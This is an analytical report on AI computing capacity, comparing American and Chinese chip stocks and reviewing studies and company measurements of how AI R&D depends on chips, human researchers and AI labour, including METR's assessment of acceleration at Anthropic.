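A lab short of chips probably can't make deep cuts to its research compute just by dropping small, speculative experiments. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) added up all the compute used to develop Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, from the first experiments to the last checks. It found that 13% of the runs used nearly 90% of the compute. Cancelling all the others would have freed little more than a tenth, so a deep cut has to include the large experiments that test whether an idea still works at scale.

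A shortage of compute can limit even the flagship model if the developer is small enough. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs at least $160 million, more than MiniMax spent on all its R&D compute in a year. China as a whole could easily supply the chips for such a run, but MiniMax would have needed several times its budget to pay for it.

### World and American totals

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were in operation if a chip takes one quarter to install, or about 12 million if it takes two.

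From 2022 the world's AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. Growth has since slowed somewhat, and in November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at 2.6-fold for the latest year. Epoch AI finds that the new capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will also settle near 2.5-fold a year.

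With the world's compute growing 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold lead in chips equals two and a half years of growth, and a country that stopped acquiring chips would lose 60% of its share of that compute in a year. Its share of the world's capacity to run AI agents would shrink even faster. Data Insights estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year when raw arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

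Five American developers used a little over 6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
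| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together that is 38% of the chips in operation if installation takes one quarter, and just over half if it takes two. The rest serve other AI companies, advertising and recommendation systems, and cloud customers. A growing developer can still get these chips if it outbids their current users.

The OpenAI figure is the best supported. The company disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A second calculation, from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, gives a similar result of 1.64 million H100 equivalents. The Anthropic figure starts from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which is not a neutral source. The memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's,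 but Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could each explain part of the difference.

The American total is harder to estimate, because an American company can own a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese customer uses. At the 77% share in Heim's 2025 chart, the United States would have about 15 million of the 20 million.

### Two counts of China's chips

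In 2026, ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's compute on successive days. Both were about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, or 14% of the world's total. The writers compared their results only after finishing and were surprised that they matched.

Zakaria, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, counted chips by where China got them.

| Source of chips | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
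| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Sales records and company reports support the figures for legal and domestic chips fairly well. The figures for smuggled and rented chips come from simulations that combine scattered reports with assumptions about what went unreported. The count also uses the advertised speed of Chinese chips, which they may not reach, and doesn't subtract chips that have burnt out.

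In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Corvino started from the work that China's chips do. Chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds, video generation, surveillance and other uses would keep about 237,000 H100 equivalents busy around the clock. Three hundred million casual users sending a few short queries a day need only about 1,000. Chips that serve users aren't always busy, because traffic dips at night and operators keep some capacity in reserve. Corvino assumed 55% use, which raises the total to 431,000.

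On this count, training needs about 298 million chip-hours a year. That figure is scaled up from what DeepSeek disclosed about one model, then raised by half because Corvino suspects Chinese developers of understating their compute. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilization, training takes another 128,000 chips, bringing the subtotal to about 558,000.

Corvino got from that figure to 2.8 million by assuming that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment, because the rest are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. Assuming 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million.

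So the two estimates differ by a factor of five until the last step. Zakaria's method counts every chip, used or not, while Corvino's counts only the chips needed for known work, so Corvino has to guess how many are idle. That guess seems to count some idleness twice. By Corvino's figures, about 271,000 chips are busy at a given moment, after subtracting pauses in training and serving. If those are the 20% of chips in use, China has 1.4 million chips.

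The agreement is therefore weak evidence for 2.8 million. The counts are more useful for estimating how busy China's chips are. If China has between 1.8 and 4.8 million chips and its known work needs 558,000, that work needs between 12% and 31% of them. This is hard to reconcile with a general shortage, or with Lin's remark that Alibaba's deliveries to customers used up most of its compute. Corvino may have missed a lot of work, particularly military work, which leaves few public traces. Alibaba may also be short of chips while others sit idle elsewhere. Corvino suggests that China has enough chips for serving users but too few of the best ones, which its developers need for training.

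A reader of Zakaria's article cited a third figure, from a speech on a Chinese government website, of 1.59 million petaflops for China's AI compute at the end of 2025. An H100 runs at about one petaflop, so this would be about 1.6 million H100s, compared with Zakaria's count of 1.8 million without the rented chips. But an H100 runs about twice as fast with less precise numbers, and if the official figure refers to those, it is equivalent to only 0.8 million H100s.

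If the United States has 15 million chips, it has between five and six times as many as China when China's rented chips are included, and more than eight times as many when they aren't. The gap between companies is wider. All the chips available to China come to about 1.6 times what OpenAI alone uses, and in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, by Epoch AI's figures.

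### What a lost chip would have produced

A compute budget shows how many chips an activity used, but not how much worse the activity would have gone with fewer. Suppose two developers have identical budgets, and each uses 90% of its R&D compute for experiments. The first runs every test three times to be safe and would make nearly the same discoveries with half the chips. The second has a queue of promising ideas that it can test only on large models, so with half the chips it would make only half as many discoveries.

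A rising research share also doesn't prove that research has become more dependent on chips. Olmo 3's developers may have run more experiments because the new training stages required it, or because having more chips let them be more thorough.

A sensible developer divides its chips so that one more would do about as much good in research as in serving users. That division shows how the two uses compare at the current budget, but not what either is worth or how quickly the value of each remaining chip rises as others are removed. METR lists the split of R&D spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI assistants (a growing share) as one of the biggest unknowns in the field. Even if every company published its split, measuring the effect of a shortage would still require comparing research done with more chips to research done with fewer.

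## Statistical studies of how far research depends on chips

Outsiders can't take away a developer's chips to see what happens to its research, so they have studied what developers bought as prices changed, retrained old kinds of model beside new ones, counted citations, and asked researchers how they would cope with fewer chips. Their results disagree widely. Converted to a common scale, they imply that a developer that lost 90% of its chips but none of its staff would keep between 10% and about 70% of its research.

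### What developers bought as chips got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) from the purchases of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They didn't need to measure research output. If a company picks the cheapest mix of chips and staff for the research it wants, a rise in wages relative to chip prices should push it towards chips, and the size of the shift shows how easily one replaces the other. Their regression is:

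log(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with a σ of 2 will use four times as much compute per worker. With a σ of 0.5 it will use 41% more, and with a σ of 0 it will use the same amount as before.

Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, though the years they list add up to only 25. DeepSeek, the one company under export controls, accounted for two of them. Staff numbers came from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Wages came from company accounts for most of DeepMind's years and three of OpenAI's, and they pieced together the rest from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. They had no figures for research compute, so they added up the estimated training compute of each company's models for the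 year and took a third of it.

The first regression put σ, the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers, at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make them good substitutes. The second added training compute in order to count near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, and σ fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers can't make up for any of the lost experiments.

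An invented example shows how the same purchases can give both answers. Suppose the price of an operation falls to a tenth, a company's wages and staff stay the same, and it buys a thousand times as much research compute. Measured in operations, σ is 3, because a tenfold fall in price came with a thousandfold rise in quantity, and 10³ is 1,000. Now suppose the company's largest models also grew a thousandfold. Each near-frontier experiment then takes a thousand times the operations at a tenth of the price, so it costs a hundred times more. The company still runs as many of these experiments as before, so σ measured in experiments is 0.

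The right answer depends on whether researchers can keep learning from small models as frontier models grow. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed σ. But they have better data for the version that uses raw compute.

### A number of experiments that never changes

To count near-frontier experiments, Whitfill and Wu needed the ratio of research compute to training compute. They set it to one-third for every company in every year, so the number of experiments never changes in their data. They concede in a footnote that this could make the second estimate "badly wrong".

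It also changes what the second regression measures. At a given level of training compute, only staff numbers can vary. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means that developers with the same training compute employed about as many people whether wages were high or low relative to chip prices. It does not measure what happens when a developer runs more or fewer experiments. Their argument against the raw version is also weaker, because they calculated compute per worker from training compute, so adding training compute to the regression was almost bound to change the result.

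The one-third figure comes from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. The report probably drew on OpenAI's investor documents, where "training" covers much more than final training runs. In the later budget estimates, other R&D used about three (MiniMax) to nine (OpenAI) times as much compute as the final runs.

The regression uses only changes over time, so a multiple that is wrong by the same factor every year doesn't affect the result. But the multiple has probably changed. The Allen Institute's rose from about 1 in an earlier project to 4.6 for Olmo 3.

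Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis with different data and methods. The table gives their estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets.

| Version | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
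| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The paper describes all these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1. Calculating the price of compute differently changed the estimate from good substitutes to mild complements, though the standard error is large enough that the true value could easily be 1.

The raw estimate has two further problems. First, chips got much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and developers used much more compute per worker, but they were also learning that bigger models work better. They would have bought more chips even at constant prices, which pushes the estimate of σ up. Second, the method assumes that a company can buy as many chips as it likes at the going rate. A developer that can't get more chips will keep the same compute per worker when wages rise, which pushes the estimate down. Whitfill and Wu later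 worked with Cunningham and colleagues, and the group calls the findings "inconclusive".

### Measuring what the research achieved

An older study, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022), did measure results. The researchers collected 136 published results on two standard computer vision tests: naming what is in a picture and finding objects in it. They recorded how far each model improved on the usual baselines of its time, how much compute it took, and how strong its authors' track records were. To score the track records, they trained a neural network to predict a paper's citations from its authors' careers.

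In the data, 1% more compute was associated with 0.15–0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human talent was associated with 0.28–0.30% faster progress. The estimates of σ were close to 1, but the formula used to estimate it is an approximation that works best when σ is near 1, so it is poorly suited to detecting a value far from 1.

The compute figures cover the published model but not the experiments that led to it. A bigger network also tends to score better even if its designers had no new ideas, so the elasticity of 0.15–0.18 combines gains from research with gains from simply training a larger model.

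### Do discoveries need large experiments?

Whitfill and Wu's two answers differ over whether experiments have to grow with the frontier. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied this by training small language models with and without well-known inventions of the past decade. They measured how much compute each invention saved in reaching the same performance. Most saved less than half the compute. Together, the inventions reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying their separate savings would suggest a 21.7-fold reduction.

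The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gained a larger advantage over the design it replaced, the LSTM, as models grew. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to match a transformer at a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much at a better level. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trends for both designs to about 10^22 operations, the compute of a typical notable model of 2023, and estimated a ratio in the hundreds. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data also became more valuable with scale.

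At that 2023 scale, all the inventions together cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of about 3,360, compared with only about 20 at 10^16 operations. Between those two scales, the saving grew on average by a little more than a factor of two with each tenfold increase in compute.

This qualifies Epoch AI's point that a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold if both sides get the same improvement. When the transformer arrived, a developer with ten times the compute gained more from it, so the gap in performance widened, but only once. Two developers that both use transformers are again tenfold apart, and the gap widens again only when somebody finds another invention of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of growing models whose efficiency improves by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM but doesn't improve when measured against an ordinary transformer.

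They also warn that a developer with few chips may miss such an invention, because it can look only modestly useful, or even harmful, in a small test. Their own experiments are partly reassuring, because the transformer's growing advantage was already visible in models with at most 29 million weights, about a sixtieth of the size on which Lin's team at Alibaba tests its ideas. A developer limited to small experiments can therefore test each idea at several model sizes and look for a gain that grows with size.

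The trend may not continue, though. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated it over several orders of magnitude, so a small error in the slope would change the result a great deal. Finding a promising idea may therefore take few chips, but confirming it before a large final run takes many. The study also didn't test reinforcement learning or the choice of training data, both of which are now very important.

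### Papers and their GPUs

If more chips lead to more discoveries, researchers with more chips should write more influential papers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,517 papers on large AI models, most of them accepted by eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024, and surveyed 229 authors. Citations rose modestly with the number of GPUs and more clearly with the GPUs' combined speed. At the one conference that publishes its rejections, rejected papers had used fewer GPUs on average, but the two groups looked very similar overall.

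In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) found that ten times the GPU capability was associated with a citation ranking 3.5 percentile points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 5.8. They collected 13,921 papers from three conferences on language processing and calculated GPU capability by multiplying the number of GPUs each paper reported by the speed of one GPU. For the citation analysis, they used the 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave enough detail, and ranked each against others on the same topic from the same year.

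In a model of citation counts, the same tenfold increase went with 61% more citations, even though the effect above seems tiny. Both results can be true because a few papers collect a large share of all citations, so chips may do little for a typical paper and much more for a rare hit. The 61% corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.2, close to what Besiroglu and colleagues found in computer vision.

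These results don't show that the GPUs caused the citations. A famous laboratory attracts both money for chips and readers for its papers, and sensible managers give more chips to better ideas. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the authors' and institutions' earlier success, using a slightly smaller sample, the estimate fell from 3.1 points to 2.7, but they couldn't adjust for the quality of the idea.

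Other errors make chips look less important than they are. Chen and colleagues know how many GPUs a paper reported but not how long those GPUs ran, so an afternoon's work counts the same as three months' work on the same machines. For 65 of the 140 papers that Hao and colleagues could check, the author had used more GPUs than the paper reported, sometimes for experiments the paper left out. Studies of papers also miss the projects that researchers abandoned for lack of chips.

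Rankings can't measure how a shortage affects the field as a whole. If every laboratory lost half its chips, the average paper would still be at the 50th percentile. The accepted papers in Hao and colleagues' collection also used a median of four GPUs, so they provide little evidence about a company with a million.

### What researchers and managers expect

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked more than 400 AI researchers what held them back. More of them named talent than compute as important to a project's success, and more would spend extra money on talent. They also rejected projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute. Researchers in universities and companies gave similar answers. But people tend to choose projects that fit the chips they have, so someone who never considers training a large model may not feel short of compute.

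Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which AI researchers imagined having abundant AI labour. They expected the time experiments take to hold them back, but thought AI labour could get more out of limited compute, for example by designing better experiments, catching bugs and stopping failed runs early. Overall, they guessed that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster. If "abundant" means unlimited, that range corresponds to a σ between 0.5 and 0.81.

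*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecast behind *AI 2027*, also draws on researchers' opinions. It estimates that if AI systems sped up the coding part of research about a hundredfold, research as a whole would go only five times faster, partly because researchers would still be waiting for experiments. For AI systems that match the best human researchers in every respect and work thirty times faster, it estimates a 25-fold speed-up, based mainly on a survey of AI researchers about hypothetical scenarios.

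The survey's answers imply an elasticity of research with respect to compute of about 0.43. At that elasticity, a fivefold cut in chips would halve the speed of research by human staff. If AI systems did all the research, the same cut would reduce it to less than a third of its speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland say their forecast relies heavily on intuition, and they replaced the model in December 2025.

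A developer's budget reflects how much its managers think research depends on chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a developer divides its money sensibly, each input's share of research spending equals that input's elasticity. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up all the rest, its elasticity would be about 0.67.

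The table uses these estimates to show how much research a developer would keep if it had a tenth of the chips and the same human staff. The rows that use σ assume equal weights for chips and labour, and the others assume a constant elasticity.

| Evidence | Estimate | Research left |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-vision results | Elasticity 0.15–0.18 | 67–72% |
| Developers' purchases, raw compute | σ = 2.58 | 46% |
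| Survey behind *AI 2027* | Elasticity 0.43 | 37% |
| Developers' purchases, other compute prices | σ = 0.89 | 29% |
| Interviews with AI researchers | σ = 0.5–0.81 | 18–27% |
| Research budgets | Elasticity 0.67 | 21% |
| Developers' purchases, near-frontier experiments | σ near 0 | 10% |

The highest and lowest estimates are the least convincing. The computer-vision figure mostly measures how a larger model scores on a test. The 10% figure depends on a count of experiments that never varied, and it assumes that the developer still aims at final runs of the old size. The rows between them rely on guesses, or on prices that developers may not have paid. These middle rows all imply that a developer's research would fall by a smaller percentage than its number of chips, but still by more than half.

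*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, because the assumption is plausible and keeps the model simple.

### Assigning chips at random

A developer could answer much of this question with its own experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute each research team gets. Good teams and promising ideas would then be no more likely to get extra chips, so a consistent difference in results between teams with many chips and teams with few would be due to the chips.

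The drawback is the expense. They suggest a cheaper version that varies the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be for a company to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. That would be another opinion survey, but the managers would know their own projects.

Doubling a team's chips is probably too small a change for a real experiment. According to the CES formula, a team with twice the chips and the same staff would do 33% more research at a σ of 0.5 and 46% more at a σ of 2. If the output of similar teams typically varies by a factor of two, the developer would need about a thousand teams in each group to tell those results apart by the usual statistical standards. If it instead cut some teams' chips tenfold, they would do 18% as much research as before at a σ of 0.5 and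 43% as much at a σ of 2. About ten teams in each group would then be enough, but few managers would volunteer their teams for such a large cut.

The teams would also have to work fairly independently. If a team with few chips can read a well-supplied team's results, it will do better than it would in a company where every team is short of chips. The experiment would need to last long enough for teams to learn to work with fewer chips.

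A variation could test whether experiments must grow as frontier models do, which can't be determined from Whitfill and Wu's data. The developer would give two groups of teams the same total compute, but allow only one group to spend it on large runs. If the teams limited to small runs found equally good improvements, and those improvements still worked in a full-sized model, a chip shortage would be a much less serious problem for a developer.

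## Laboratory measurements: AI systems as research labour

AI companies have begun to publish figures on the share of their research that AI systems do. The larger that share is, the more of a company's research labour depends on its chips.

### How chips become researchers

The number of AI researchers a developer can run is:

inference chips × efficiency ÷ chips per AI researcher

Only the inference chips set aside for research count here, not those that serve users. Efficiency starts at 1 and reaches 2 when better software lets the same chips do twice as much of the same work. Suppose a developer sets aside 10,000 chips and each AI system doing research needs five. The developer can run 2,000 such systems, or 4,000 once efficiency has doubled. Heim uses the same arithmetic for "virtual employees".

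With ten times the chips, the developer could run 20,000 copies, but it wouldn't get ten times the research, because many copies would try the same ideas. Economists allow for this duplication by raising the amount of parallel work to a power below 1. If the power is 0.5, ten times the copies produce about 3.2 times the output, and ten times the output would take a hundred times the copies. If it is 0.8, ten times the copies produce about 6.3 times the output. Running each copy faster avoids this duplication, since one fast researcher doesn't repeat its own work. At a power of 0.5, doubling every copy's speed raises output as much as running four times as many copies.

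*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates and finds that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. The most relevant estimate is based on the falling price of running open models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, it is 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8.

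If the computing power needed to run an AI researcher of a given ability falls 2.5-fold a year, a developer whose chip stock is frozen could still run 2.5 times as many of them each year. A rival whose chip stock also grows 2.5-fold a year gets both gains, so its AI workforce grows about sixfold a year.

### AI researchers and experiments need the same chips

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, describes how research depends on labour and compute with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

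research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

The exponents are rough guesses. The table applies them to two hypothetical developers with 1,000 human researchers each. One has 50,000 research chips and the other has 5,000. Each divides its chips between experiments and AI researchers to produce the most research, and an AI researcher can do anything a human researcher can.

| Chips per AI researcher | Larger developer: chips used for AI researchers | Smaller developer: chips used for AI researchers | Larger developer's lead in research |
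|---|---|---|---|
| No AI researchers exist | 0% | 0% | 2.8 times |
| 50 | 10% | 0% | 2.8 times |
| 10 | 46% | 0% | 4.1 times |
| 1 | 54% | 46% | 8.5 times |

If each AI researcher needs ten chips, the larger developer runs 2,300 AI researchers. The smaller developer should run none, because it has so few chips that each is more useful for experiments. If each AI researcher needs only one chip, the smaller developer does 46% more research than it could with human staff alone, while the larger does 4.4 times as much.

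The lead grows because the two developers have equal numbers of human researchers, who contribute a smaller share of the work as AI does more. Duplicated work would make the lead smaller, but it would still grow. If the whole research effort were raised to the power of 0.5 to account for this duplication, the lead would grow from 1.7 to 2.9 times instead of from 2.8 to 8.5 times.

The same model shows why the compute used for AI researchers can rise very suddenly. The larger developer should run no AI researchers while each needs more than about 61 chips, but should give them nearly half its research compute when each needs only ten.

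### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of the task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

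Claude graded its own role, and outsiders can't check the grades because Anthropic published neither the task list nor the individual ratings. Tadepalli notes that the company weighted each category by the staff time spent on it. The 26% therefore measures how staff divide their working time among tasks, and is weak evidence of how much more research gets done. The jump from 1% may also exaggerate the change, since many tasks could have been just below the threshold in February and just above it in August.

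AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research and development compute during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If research and development uses about half of Anthropic's compute, that would be 6% of the total, the share Dean forecast for the leading developer in late 2027. However, one week is a small sample, and Dean's 6% was for AI researchers better than any human.

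When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it said that internal coding inference's share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months, in a statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. OpenAI didn't disclose the starting or final share, but the share must have started below 1%, since it can't exceed 100%. If it ended at 12%, like Anthropic's, it started at 0.12%, and the share left for other uses fell by only about an eighth. The statement shows that OpenAI's managers found a rapidly growing use for chips that could have run experiments, which is better evidence of value than a survey answer. However, a 100-fold increase in compute share doesn't mean that OpenAI had a hundred times as much research labour.

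### From lines of code to research

By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, according to gentic.news. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, each contributor added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024.

Kwa calculates that that eightfold increase would multiply researchers' output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8, if they used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else. Under Greenblatt's formula, overall research would then be about 1.8 times as fast with compute unchanged. To double the pace, each researcher would have to become about 3.5 times as productive.

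The 2.8-fold rise in researchers' output hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for their other work. If it is a poor substitute, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, researchers move most of their time out of coding, so coding must have become 23 times faster to produce eight times the code. Their output then rises 2.75-fold. If it is a good substitute, with an elasticity of 2, they code most of the day, coding is only about five times faster, and their output rises 2.91-fold.

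The assumption about working time matters more. If coding took 30% of the day instead of half, the gain would be 1.9-fold. AI also tends to write longer code. In an early trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as much code for a task when they could use AI, although the comparison covered only ten developers. The same correction cuts Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the gain per researcher to about 2-fold. Some of the extra code is barely useful, such as a tool for drawing a diagram of a project's tasks that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa settles on a gain of about 2.5-fold and warns that colleagues at METR disagree.

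AI-written code is also sloppier and less well understood than human-written code, according to *My picture of the present in AI*. The post argues that this does limited damage in AI research, where experiments are mostly small, self-contained projects.

### What researchers report

Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI increased the value of their work by a median factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by a factor of 3. METR expects speed to overstate value. For example, a worker can finish Kwa's diagram tool twenty times faster without the company gaining much. On one version of the value question, respondents estimated a 1.3-fold gain for March 2025 and a twofold gain for March 2026.

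Workers are poor judges of their own speed. In METR's randomised trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks took 19% longer. METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools. Tasks took 18% less time for programmers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. The true benefit was probably larger, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI tended to drop out of a trial in which AI was sometimes forbidden.

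Anthropic's staff reported a much higher figure, a roughly fourfold gain, in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. In May, METR (2026) judged an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, to be weak evidence because of its sample size, its coarse answer options and the way it framed the questions.

Anthropic argued that the fourfold productivity gain was far too small to double its overall progress, which would take a gain roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making researchers five times faster would be enough.

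The disagreement is about how strongly progress depends on chips. If researchers have to work 40 times faster to double progress, the elasticity of progress with respect to labour is about 0.19. If labour and compute are the only inputs and their elasticities add up to 1, compute has an elasticity of 0.81, and a developer that lost 90% of its chips would keep 15% of its progress. On Redwood Research's guess, it would keep 27%. So a company that plays down the effect of its AI researchers implies that a chip shortage would hurt it more.

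### Twice the pace at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in autumn 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence they found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a news article on the assessment, the main result is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR measured this on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

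METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had suspected that Mythos jumped suddenly because of an unusually large training run. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the wider acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become twice as productive has good reason to double their experimental compute too, since extra ideas are worth little until somebody tests them. Greenblatt's formula then attributes 55% of the joint gain to labour and 45% to compute. If the joint gain is METR's 80%, AI labour accounts for 44% of the speed-up.

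A developer that couldn't get those extra chips would have gained much less from the same AI. If researchers become twice as productive, research goes twice as fast when compute also doubles, but only 1.46 times as fast when compute stays fixed. METR saw no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic over the next year, but Anthropic can buy more chips, so its experience is a poor guide to what equally good AI would do for a company under export controls.

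Anthropic's public statements have been more cautious than METR's. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. The small difference matters because Anthropic uses a doubling as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

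### Fifteen per cent needed, about nine per cent estimated

Could AI labour become good enough to keep accelerating progress with no more chips or human researchers? Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the research loop would have to be by multiplying three elasticities:

- **Algorithms with respect to research effort.** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
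- **Research effort with respect to AI capabilities.** This is the unknown.
- **Capabilities with respect to algorithmic efficiency.** They set this at 6.5, because multiplying training compute by 2.7 has gone with a gain of about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

The product exceeds 1 if the unknown exceeds 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. At that threshold, an algorithm that is 1% more efficient would add 0.065 points to the index and raise research effort by 1%, enough to produce the next improvement.

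For the actual figure, they spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which works out to a compounded gain of about 9% per point. That puts the strength of the research loop at about 0.56, too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but strong enough to more than double the effect of a lasting handicap in research.

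The 9% figure is uncertain. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and it describes people's productivity rather than research as a whole, which also needs compute. The staff were describing Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. The figure is also an average over a period in which the effect was growing. By Kwa's figures, code per contributor at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to eight times in the second quarter of 2026.

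Cunningham and colleagues describe a second method, which avoids surveys but requires knowing what share of research spending goes on running AI researchers. They had no data on that share, and Anthropic published its 12% figure two days after the date on their paper. If compute is two-thirds of research spending, that figure implies that AI researchers take about 8% of the total. By an older estimate, one more index point is worth roughly 15–30% more copies. Multiplying the two gives a gain of 1–2% per point. This method assumes that Anthropic already spends the right amount on AI researchers, so it underestimates the gain if the company's spending has not yet caught up with their usefulness.

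The table shows how the comparison changes with one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 15% | 9% |
| AI made staff twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 19% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |
| Spending shares replace the survey | 15% | 1–2% |

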